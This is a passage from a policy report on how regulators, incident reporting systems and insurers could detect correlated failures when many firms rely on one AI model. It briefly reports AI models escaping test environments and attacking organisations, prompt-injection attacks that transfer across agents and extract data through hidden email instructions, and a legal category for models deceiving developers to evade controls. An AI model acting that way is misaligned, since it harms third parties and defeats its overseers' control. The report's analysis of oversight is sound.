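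If reach were enough, almost any fault in a popular product would qualify, and the condition about capabilities would mean very little. A better argument for covering correlated errors is that they may grow with capability, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. If that holds for current models, correlated errors are partly a feature of the most advanced ones, though Jo and colleagues' work on question difficulty weakens this argument. No court has ruled on these arguments.

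If the systemic-risk rules do not cover a model's errors, the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems might. These apply to particular uses, such as hiring, and Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary chatbots fall outside them. A recent amending law has also postponed the main high-risk requirements, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

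### What the Code of Practice requires developers to assess

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Every developer of a systemic-risk model that signs it must assess four risks:

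- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing control of a model
- help with large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

Correlated failure across deployers is not among them. The cyber attack category covers a model that helps criminals break into banks, but it does not clearly cover a model that the same hidden instruction can fool at hundreds of companies.

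Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They compile a list of possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, then analyse the nature and sources of each one and decide which are systemic. Several items in the Code's guidance on this step describe parts of the correlated-risk problem:

| Correlated risk | Related items in the Code | Must every signatory assess it? |
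|---|---|---|
| An update causes errors at banks and clinics | Unreliable performance, number of business users, cascading effects | No, only if the developer judges it systemic |
| One hidden instruction fools many firms' assistants | Weak guardrails, access to tools, impact out of proportion to its cause | No, unless it forms part of one of the four mandatory risks |
| Agents at many firms make the same trade | "Colluding", mis-coordination, interaction with other AI systems | No, only if the developer judges it systemic |
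| Rival developers' models make the same mistakes | Information about similar models | No, and each developer assesses only its own model |

A developer could use this guidance to justify a serious study of correlated failure. But the Code repeats the Act's capability condition as an essential feature of a systemic risk, and treats reach and cascading effects only as contributing features. A developer could therefore record that a million businesses use its model, conclude that ordinary errors in those deployments are not specific to advanced capabilities, and do no further analysis.

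The method for judging whether a risk is acceptable has a similar bias. For the four mandatory risks, developers set tiers based on what a model can do, though they may add other measures. A capability-based tier would stay the same if the number of hospitals using the model rose from ten to a thousand.

The Code gives the AI Office some useful information. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that includes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. For at least ten years after release, it must also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, as far as it knows. The AI Office could compare these documents across developers to see which sectors rely on which models. But the Code doesn't require a common format, and a developer may know little about customers who reach its model through another company's software.

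The experts who chaired the drafting of this part of the Code wanted a narrow scope. They assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 developers, and urged the Commission to say that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. This would let a small office concentrate on the most dangerous abilities, but would make it harder to use the same rules against ordinary errors in widely used models.

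### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, it can request information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

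Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access to a model may include its source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, if there is early evidence that the developer has broken the rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

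These powers could help the Commission investigate a shared fault that it already suspected. It could ask a developer what changed in an update and which customers received it, then test the old and new versions. It would still need the affected companies to tell it which answers were wrong.

One way the Commission could learn of such a problem is through complaints, which the law lets downstream providers make about the developer of a model they use. Three complaints about the same model from unconnected software companies would be a useful signal. But a complaint has to allege that the developer broke the rules, and an unexplained increase in errors may not show that.

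The other channel is the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks across the EU. Article 90 of the Act allows an alert when a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Because that wording does not mention advanced capabilities, the panel may have more room to raise a shared fault than the definition of systemic risk suggests. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, but the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists its subject as incidents in which developers lost control of models.

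Those incidents also led to the first known use of the new powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

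No known use of the powers concerns what happens when many deployers rely on one model. The closest is a set of requests that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described in a speech. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying that they covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Answers about monitoring might describe how developers detect misuse, or they might reveal how customers depend on a model, but the public accounts do not make clear which.

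Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, which were tests that went wrong, because it exempts research. That objection would be weaker if a faulty update to a model already on sale caused a shared failure, since the exemption protects models used for research before they reach the market.

Staffing also limits the AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. In 2025 they also warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier AI developments and consider what they meant for its work. The new panel partly fills that gap, but most of its members have full-time jobs elsewhere.

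### The UK and US institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body within the government's technology department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025, when ministers told it to focus more on crime and national security. It tests whether models can help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they might escape human control, and how easily users can bypass the models' safeguards. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. As the Code's chairs remarked, it has no regulation to enforce, so its early access to models depends on agreements with developers.

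The UK institute studies the wider effects of AI in addition to running its testing programme. Its Systemic Safety Grants, worth up to £200,000 each, fund outside research on risks that arise when AI spreads through society, including unexpected failures in sectors such as finance. Its first report on AI trends, published in December 2025, examined public software connectors that let AI agents use financial services and found that a growing number allow agents to take actions as well as read data. These connectors show what agents could do, but not which firms use them or which models the agents run on.

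The institute has also supported work on vulnerabilities that AI models share. In 2025 it co-sponsored a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, to attack 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, which supports the concern that buying from a different developer may not protect a firm. The competition could not measure how many real companies were exposed to the same attack.

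The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI develops voluntary standards, signs testing agreements with developers, and evaluates AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also assesses foreign models. It cannot compel a developer to take part, though bills before Congress would create a regulator with stronger powers.

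CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to assessing a weakness shared across deployments. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also reported a steep rise in downloads of DeepSeek models. Together, these findings suggest how far an attack might spread, but only roughly, because a downloaded copy may never be used or may serve thousands of customers.

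In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information about the security of AI agents, including threats specific to multi-agent systems, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Standards for identifying agents could later help someone trace which ones share a model. Neither project gives CAISI data on where companies use agents.

### The international network

The UK and US institutes, the EU through its AI Office, and institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and other countries belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no powers of its own. In July 2025 it published the results of a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks. The members wanted to make tests more consistent between countries, and they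 did not compare deployments.

The network could still influence what developers assess. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code, signatories must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the network if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for this purpose. If the network found that leading models shared a dangerous error, the AI Office could therefore bring that finding to every signatory's attention.

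Correlated risk can lose priority, as it did in the *International AI Safety Report*. An international group of experts produced the first edition in January 2025 with support from the UK institute, and it included a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on risks from the most advanced capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy but has no separate section on single points of failure.

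### Why testing one model cannot reveal shared dependence

A test before release can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but not how those mistakes will coincide, because that depends on who adopts the model and what they use it for.

Suppose an institute finds that a model answers exactly 1% of questions wrongly and always gives the same answer to the same question. One hundred firms then adopt it. If they all ask it the same randomly chosen question, there is a 1% chance that all 100 get a wrong answer. If each firm asks a separate, randomly chosen question, the errors are independent, and even ten wrong answers at once are extremely unlikely. The model, its error rate and the number of firms are the same in both cases, so the institute could not tell the two cases apart by improving its test.

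Real deployments fall somewhere in between, and they change over time. Firms add their own instructions, data and tools, which may remove a fault or create a new one. A developer may update the model after the test, or a software company may switch to a different one without telling its customers. Two agents that work well alone can start a price war when they interact. An institute can simulate some of these situations, but it has to guess which firms' agents will interact and on what terms.

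Testers could still learn more by comparing models. An institute that has put the same private questions to 30 models could calculate how often they all fail together, using several baselines, as Jo and colleagues recommend. It could also check whether a successful attack on a new model works on older ones. These results would show which errors and weaknesses could spread across firms. To estimate actual exposure, someone would also need a record of which firms use each model for which tasks.

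The institutes do not have that record. The Code asks signatories to give outside evaluators access to a model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but it does not ask for customer lists or the outcomes of customers' decisions. Developers have good reason to protect this information, which could expose trade secrets and personal data.

### Applying the four requirements

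| Requirement | EU AI Office | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight across firms | Developers' reports and answers to its requests, but no register of deployers | Test results, research grants and public data | Test results and public data |
| A way to measure dependence | A count of business users, with no known measure of joint failure | Tests of many models and work on attacks that transfer between them | Comparisons of models and download figures |
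| A mandate to look | All sectors, but only for systemic risk as the Act defines it | Mainly security risks, with some research on wider effects | Mainly national security and standards |
| Power to act | Information, access, corrections and fines | Voluntary agreements and advice | Voluntary agreements and standards |

The AI Office is stronger on power than on any other requirement, and unlike any financial authority, it can act across sectors. If the same faulty model harmed banks and clinics, the Office could deal with the developer on behalf of both. Whether it would be required to do so depends on a definition that nobody has tested in court, though the Commission could clarify its position in guidance without waiting for a case.

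The UK institute has more experience of comparing models, and the network gives it a way to share its methods with the AI Office. Together they could find out which models are likely to fail in the same ways. But laboratory tests would not show them that a clinic in Lisbon and a bank in Vienna had begun to make the same mistake on the same day. Regulators learn of such errors only if someone at the organisations where they occur reports them and names the model.

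## Incident reports: how scattered failures could be traced to one model

Even when organisations do report their errors, whether anyone can link them depends on what the form recorded.

### Forty reports with one cause

Suppose a developer moves all of a model's customers from version 6 to version 7, and the new version sometimes swaps the day and the month, so that 3 April becomes 4 March. Over the next month, forty deployers each report a different harm. For example, a clinic's patient misses a scan, a lender charges a late fee before a payment is due, and a freight company lets a shipment spoil. All forty reports go to one register that normally receives 1,000 reports about AI each month.

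Whether an analyst notices that scattered failures involve the same model depends on how the form lets them sort the reports. The usual figures below are invented, and the last column assumes that unrelated reports arrive independently at a steady rate.

| Reports sorted by | Usual number per month | Number this month | Chance of at least that many without a new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm (forty kinds) | 25 of each | 26 of each | about 45% for any one kind |
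| Developer | 300 | 340 | about 1 in 80 |
| Model and version | 60 | 100 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| Kind of failure, all models | 20 | 60 | negligible |
| Model, version and kind of failure | 2 | 42 | negligible |

Sorting the reports by harm shows no increase, because a missed scan and a spoiled shipment belong in different categories. Sorting by developer gives a weak signal, but an analyst following thirty developers would see a similar one every few months by chance. Sorting by model version makes the increase obvious. A field for the kind of failure ("misread a date") would also reveal a problem, but without the model's name nobody would know which developer to call.

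As more reports leave out the model's name, a rise in failures quickly becomes harder to distinguish from chance. If half of all reports omit it, the analyst sees 50 reports about version 7 in a month instead of the usual 30, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in 1,900 months. If nine in ten omit it, the analyst sees ten instead of six, which would occur by chance about once a year.

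The form also needs dates and configuration. The date the failure happened, rather than the date someone discovered it, shows whether the errors began after the update. The configuration covers the deployer's instructions, the connected tools and the software company that supplied the product. If all forty deployers also bought the same calendar software, that software might be the cause. To find out, someone would have to run the same inputs through versions 6 and 7, with and without the calendar software.

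### Two reporting duties in the EU

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports for developers that sign it. Providers of high-risk systems, such as companies that sell hiring software, have a separate reporting duty under the Act's *Article 73*, which sets its own deadlines.

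| | Developers of systemic-risk models | Providers of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
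| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Start date | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 73's reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the duty has little to apply to. Most systems already on the market by those dates will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

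Deployers will have to report serious incidents too. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a deployer that identifies one must tell the provider within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. That duty is also in the postponed part of the Act.

Few of the forty harms would produce a report under Article 73. Freight scheduling is probably not a high-risk use. If the clinic's software is a medical device, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and other failures go through the medical-device system. The draft guidance treats financial firms similarly, because DORA already requires them to report major technology incidents. The bank, the clinic and the freight company could therefore have the same fault but report it to different authorities, or to none.

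The thresholds also apply to each incident separately. The draft guidance counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale". Forty employers that each wrongly reject a few applicants might all fall below that threshold, even if their combined rejections would exceed it. The Act has a category for "widespread infringement", which can cover the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three EU countries at once. But such an infringement must also qualify as a serious incident, and the two-day deadline can start only after somebody has spotted the pattern.

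### The model field on the EU's forms

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a box labelled "Model". It appears beside boxes for the serial number, batch number and firmware version, so it seems to mean the model of a product, as with a car. The form also has boxes for the system's name and software version, but none for the foundation model inside the system or that model's developer. A provider could mention them in its account of the cause, but an analyst would have to read every report to find them.

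Developers use a different template, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template follows the Code, which requires signatories to name the model involved. They must also report any patterns from their own monitoring that are reasonably likely to be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. The Code defines "model" to include the relevant version, so a careful developer would also report the version.

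This is the most useful reporting requirement for finding shared faults, but it has two weaknesses. The first report can omit the cause and any patterns. These can follow in updates, due at least every four weeks, or in a final report up to 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. The developer also can't report harm it doesn't know about. The Code tells signatories to check sources such as press reports and incident databases and to make reporting easier for downstream companies, but a clinic may not know whose model its software uses.

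### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover "frontier" developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The RAISE Act will give them 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under both laws, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

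The definition matters more than the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

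California's list is almost the same. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Swapped dates fit none of these descriptions, however many firms they affect.

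The two states' forms require the same four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires a separate field for the model or version, although a developer would probably name the model in the description. New York could add such a field without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the new office can make rules requiring more information after an incident.

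Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they can do so confidentially. A deployer can therefore report a problem that the developer has missed, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports and can choose whether to read the others.

### Who has to compare the reports

None of these laws explicitly requires the authority that receives the reports to search them for a common cause. The EU comes closest. Its draft guidance describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report and immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Developers' reports also go to the Commission, through the AI Office, so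 it will receive both sets.

The Commission could then match a developer's report about version 7 with reports from product companies in several countries. But the draft guidance describes the Commission's role in a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an "alert system". The AI Board, which represents the member states, "may" review incident reporting. Even if the Commission tried to match reports, the work would be slow because the form has no box for the foundation model.

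The EU already imposes this duty for medical devices. Article 90 of its Medical Device Regulation requires the Commission to set up systems, with member states, to monitor incident data for trends and signals that may reveal new risks. The EU's incident form for these devices also requires manufacturers to count similar incidents. The draft AI incident form resembles it in many ways but omits this count.

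California and New York may pass reports to other government bodies but do not have to. Both must publish yearly summaries of anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A bank might learn from these summaries that incidents are becoming more common, but not whether its own supplier's model was involved. Both states can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. New York would still receive copies of the reports made under that standard, but California's law does not require copies.

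### What public collections can show

Public databases of AI incidents cover all sectors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and group those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies on people to submit reports, mostly news stories, and on editors to check and group them. Its entries name the alleged developer and deployer.

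Grouping articles by incident does not show which incidents share a cause. Good software will combine ten newspapers' reports of one hospital's error into one incident, but it should record the same error at ten hospitals as ten incidents, and somebody still has to connect them. The AI Incident Database has a "variant" category that helps with this, covering new cases with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an existing one. An editor can recognise a variant only if the article identifies the system.

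News stories often do not identify the model behind a failure. A journalist may name the airline whose chatbot gave bad advice but not the company that built the chatbot, and stories name the model version even less often. The press also prefers dramatic or unusual harms. A small rise in wrongly dismissed payment alerts has no obvious victim, and the banks do not want to publicise it. Coverage is likely to fall as a type of failure becomes familiar, so the number of recorded cases could drop while the problem grows.

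In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, to make reports from different countries comparable. The European Commission wants its own reporting to align with both the framework and the OECD's incident monitor. Even with that alignment, Article 73 of the EU AI Act will cover only events that caused harm, while the OECD also records "hazards", events that could have caused it.

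The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Companies in sectors such as banking already use similar centres to warn each other about cyber attacks. In 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme for companies to share anonymised AI incidents, also with a focus on security. Both could help to spread a warning about a hidden instruction that fools many assistants, but they are not designed for failures that involve no attacker, such as a model getting dates wrong.

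### How aviation finds common causes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 as a response to that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system, so people do not have to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove names and send alerts about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

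The FAA also issues an "airworthiness directive" when it finds an unsafe condition in one product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type. Every operator of that type must then comply, including those that have had no trouble. This works because the authorities know the type, serial number and owner of each registered aircraft.

AI has no equivalent of that register, and no neutral body collects near misses from deployers in every sector and protects those who report them. The comparison with aviation has limits. There are far fewer aircraft types than AI products, and pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, whereas a clerk who relies on a model's summary may never learn that the summary was wrong. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, and the same would be true for AI.

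### How software security names a shared flaw

By contrast, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), can record a flaw before anyone suffers harm. MITRE has run it since 1999 with US government funding. Hundreds of approved organisations, many of them software companies, assign numbers to flaws and list the products and versions each one affects.

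A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a software flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that thousands of products used to log their activity. Many companies did not know they had Log4j. With the number CVE-2021-44228, they could search their systems, ask suppliers about that specific flaw and tell whether two warnings concerned the same one.

CVE already covers some attacks on AI products. CVE-2025-32711, for example, describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract company data with a hidden instruction in an email. The entry names Microsoft's product but not the model it runs on, so a company with a different assistant built on the same model could not tell from the entry whether it was also at risk.

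CVE covers security weaknesses, so an error such as swapping dates would not normally qualify. A similar catalogue for AI faults would need a test that reproduces each fault, since a model may make a mistake in only one answer out of fifty. It would also need stable version names, because some developers let customers request the "latest" version of a model, and the model behind that name can change from one day to the next. CVE also has only one main funder, a weakness that became obvious in April 2025 when its contract almost lapsed.

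### A common format for financial incidents

Financial regulators have a partial solution to the problem of incompatible forms. In April 2025, the FSB published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard set of items for reporting operational incidents, including cyber attacks. A bank that operates in several countries could prepare one set of data for all its regulators, and the regulators could exchange and compare reports more easily. Each country decides whether to adopt FIRE and how much of it to use.

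FIRE covers the cause of an incident and the role of third parties, but it was not designed for AI, so regulators would also have to ask for the foundation model, its version and the kind of failure. The FSB intended the format to be usable outside finance. If health regulators adopted it with the same extra items, a central bank could compare reports from clinics and banks without converting between forms.

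The Commission has proposed a similar single entry point in the EU for incident reports that companies now make under several laws, including DORA and the data protection rules, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*. This could save companies work, but it would help to find shared faults only if the system kept the field identifying the model and someone was responsible for searching reports made under different laws.

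### Why a report may never arrive

The most common objection is that companies will not report. CalMatters (2025) cites a Stanford group's finding that only three of 13 AI companies regularly carried out incident reports. Good fields in the reports can partly make up for this. If only four of the forty deployers in the example report, the analyst still sees six date errors in version 7 instead of the usual two. A count that high would occur by chance about once in 60 months, which is enough to justify a call to the developer, though it would not prove a fault.

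Companies also worry that a report could be used as evidence against them. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the draft EU form says something similar, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. California and New York exempt reports from their public records laws, which protects companies but also keeps the details from other deployers. None of these measures waives penalties, as pilots' protections do. A waiver would be harder to justify for a company that had harmed customers, so it might be better to limit it to near misses.

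A broader duty could also produce too many reports. The draft guidance defends its narrow reading of fundamental rights by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive information that needs no action. But minor reports help an analyst look for common causes, if software can sort them. Much of this concern would be addressed if small failures required only a short form with six fixed fields, and only serious ones required a full investigation.

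The hardest cases are failures that no deployer recognises as incidents, such as one extra error in a bank's monthly sample. The draft guidance counts "significant drops in accuracy" as incidents or malfunctions, but companies have to report them only if they lead to serious harm. Only pooled results from routine checks would reveal such failures, so better reporting forms cannot solve this problem.

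### Reporting and the four requirements

Incident reporting could let a watcher see failures across firms and sectors, but the present duties cover only part of the problem. The Commission is in the best position to combine the reports, because it will receive them for both models and high-risk products, but it has no explicit mandate to look for links between them. It can make a developer correct a fault, through the AI Office. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one, but these fines do not require the developer to correct the model.

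Even a complete set of incident reports would not show which model fails more often, because incident forms do not record how many firms depend on each model or how heavily. Forty reports about a model that 40,000 firms use come from 0.1% of its users, while ten reports about a model with 200 users come from 5%.

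## Insurers: how they count losses that arrive together

Insurers have a financial reason to find out how many firms depend on each model, because one model's failure could trigger claims on many policies at once. They call this kind of exposure accumulation risk.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies against AI failures. Each pays up to $1 million, and each policyholder has a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up the full amount. The insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3.1 million. Now suppose 600 of the policyholders use the same model, and their only serious danger is a fault that hits them all.

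| | All losses independent | 600 policyholders share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | about $3.1 million | about $60 million |
| One-in-200-year cost | about $19 million | about $604 million |

In the second case, a single fault costs $600 million. An insurer that collected $15 million a year in premiums would still make a profit in about 99 years out of 100, so it would see no warning in its claims record. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. An insurer that wrongly assumed that losses were independent would hold about 3% of the capital it needed.

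Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS.

### From a list of policies to a worst case

Accumulation modelling starts with exposure data. For hurricanes, an insurer records where each building is, what it is made of and what it would cost to replace. For AI, the insurer would need each policy's limit and deductible, how the policyholder uses AI and which model each use relies on.

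The insurer then writes scenarios. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests several, including a flawed update from a major developer and a hidden instruction that spreads from one AI agent to another. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market, though the co-authors include people from other insurers, universities and AI companies.

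In one of their scenarios, an appeal court widens companies' liability for AI, and claims could rise without any technical fault, even at firms that share no model or supplier. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. A government order can also affect every user of a model. In June 2026, a US directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. According to Glass Lewis' *The Most Advanced AI Model Can Also Be the Most Fragile*, Anthropic switched the model off worldwide because it could not cleanly block only foreign nationals.

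Next, the insurer estimates the probable maximum loss, the most it would expect to pay in a severe but plausible version of a scenario. Suppose a bad update affects the model that 600 policyholders use. In a moderate version, 40% of them face claims averaging $200,000, which comes to $48 million. In a severe version, 80% face claims averaging $500,000, which comes to $240 million. The insurer also needs to estimate the probability of each version, but has no long record of similar events.

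Finally, the insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay up to $100 million for any one event, after the insurer has paid the first $20 million. In the moderate version, the reinsurer pays $28 million. In the severe version, it pays $100 million and the insurer pays $140 million. The reinsurer has accumulation risk too, because ten insurers with similar customers could each claim $100 million after the same update.

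How much the reinsurer pays depends on what counts as one event. The moderate version produces 240 claims of $200,000 each. If they have one cause, the reinsurer owes $28 million, but if they are separate events, it owes nothing. The insurer therefore gains from proving that scattered claims come from one model, while the reinsurer gains from disputing it. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider stating in their contracts what links claims. They also note that an insurer cannot enforce an exclusion for a developer's failure without logs that show what went wrong.

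### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest precedent for a loss of this kind is the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and soon withdrew it, but Windows computers had already crashed at airlines, banks and hospitals.

Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) explains how the reinsurance broker estimated the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage within two weeks. The broker searched modelling firms' catalogues for similar cyber events, listed how they differed from the outage, and adjusted them for the affected versions of Windows, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the disruption. It counted only lost business, since no attacker had stolen data or demanded a ransom, and repeated the calculation for milder and more severe versions of the outage.

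The broker had to adapt other scenarios because none specifically covered a widespread outage from a software update. AI scenarios could have similar gaps, since modellers can only include failures they have thought of.

CyberCube, which models cyber risk, also published an estimate in July. Carrier Management (2024) reported another from the insurer Coalition, and Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024) reported one from Parametrix, which models outages.

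| Estimate by | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Coalition | $270 million to $960 million |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube, including CrowdStrike's own insurance | $400 million to $1.5 billion |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, even though everyone knew the date, the product and the cause. Carrier Management reported that the rating agency Moody's expected the final figure to take a long time because cyber policies have no standard wording. Indirect dependence also made the losses harder to estimate. S&P Global reported that CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that are themselves single points of failure, so the effects spread beyond direct users.

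Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion and that insurers would cover only 10% to 20% of that (Gorelick, 2024). Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, which gave many companies time to recover before coverage began. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage hit fewer than 1% of the companies with cyber insurance.

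CyberCube expected a loss of this size every two to six years. Its one-in-200-year scenarios reach 234% of annual premiums, or about $35 billion for a market with $15 billion in premiums. Guy Carpenter thinks insurers should also worry about a run of medium-sized events, which it calls "Kitty Cats". It counted five between May 2023 and July 2024. Together, they could cost the industry more than 10% of its premiums if they fell within one reinsurance contract period. The AWS outage of October 2025 was a later example. CyberCube estimated that it affected more than 70,000 organisations and cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, according to Actuarial Review.

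Unlike claims from an outage, claims over a model's wrong answers may arrive over several years and under different types of policy. A rejected job applicant might sue under employment law, while a customer who received bad advice might allege professional negligence. An insurer's employment and professional liability teams could each see a small rise in claims without realising that one model caused both.

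Many of those policies neither cover nor exclude AI explicitly, which insurers call "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this category as of March 2026. One in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses, according to research by the broker Gallagher cited in Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

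### The missing information about models

Insurers rarely know which model each policyholder uses. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on AI use when they sell policies. They often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

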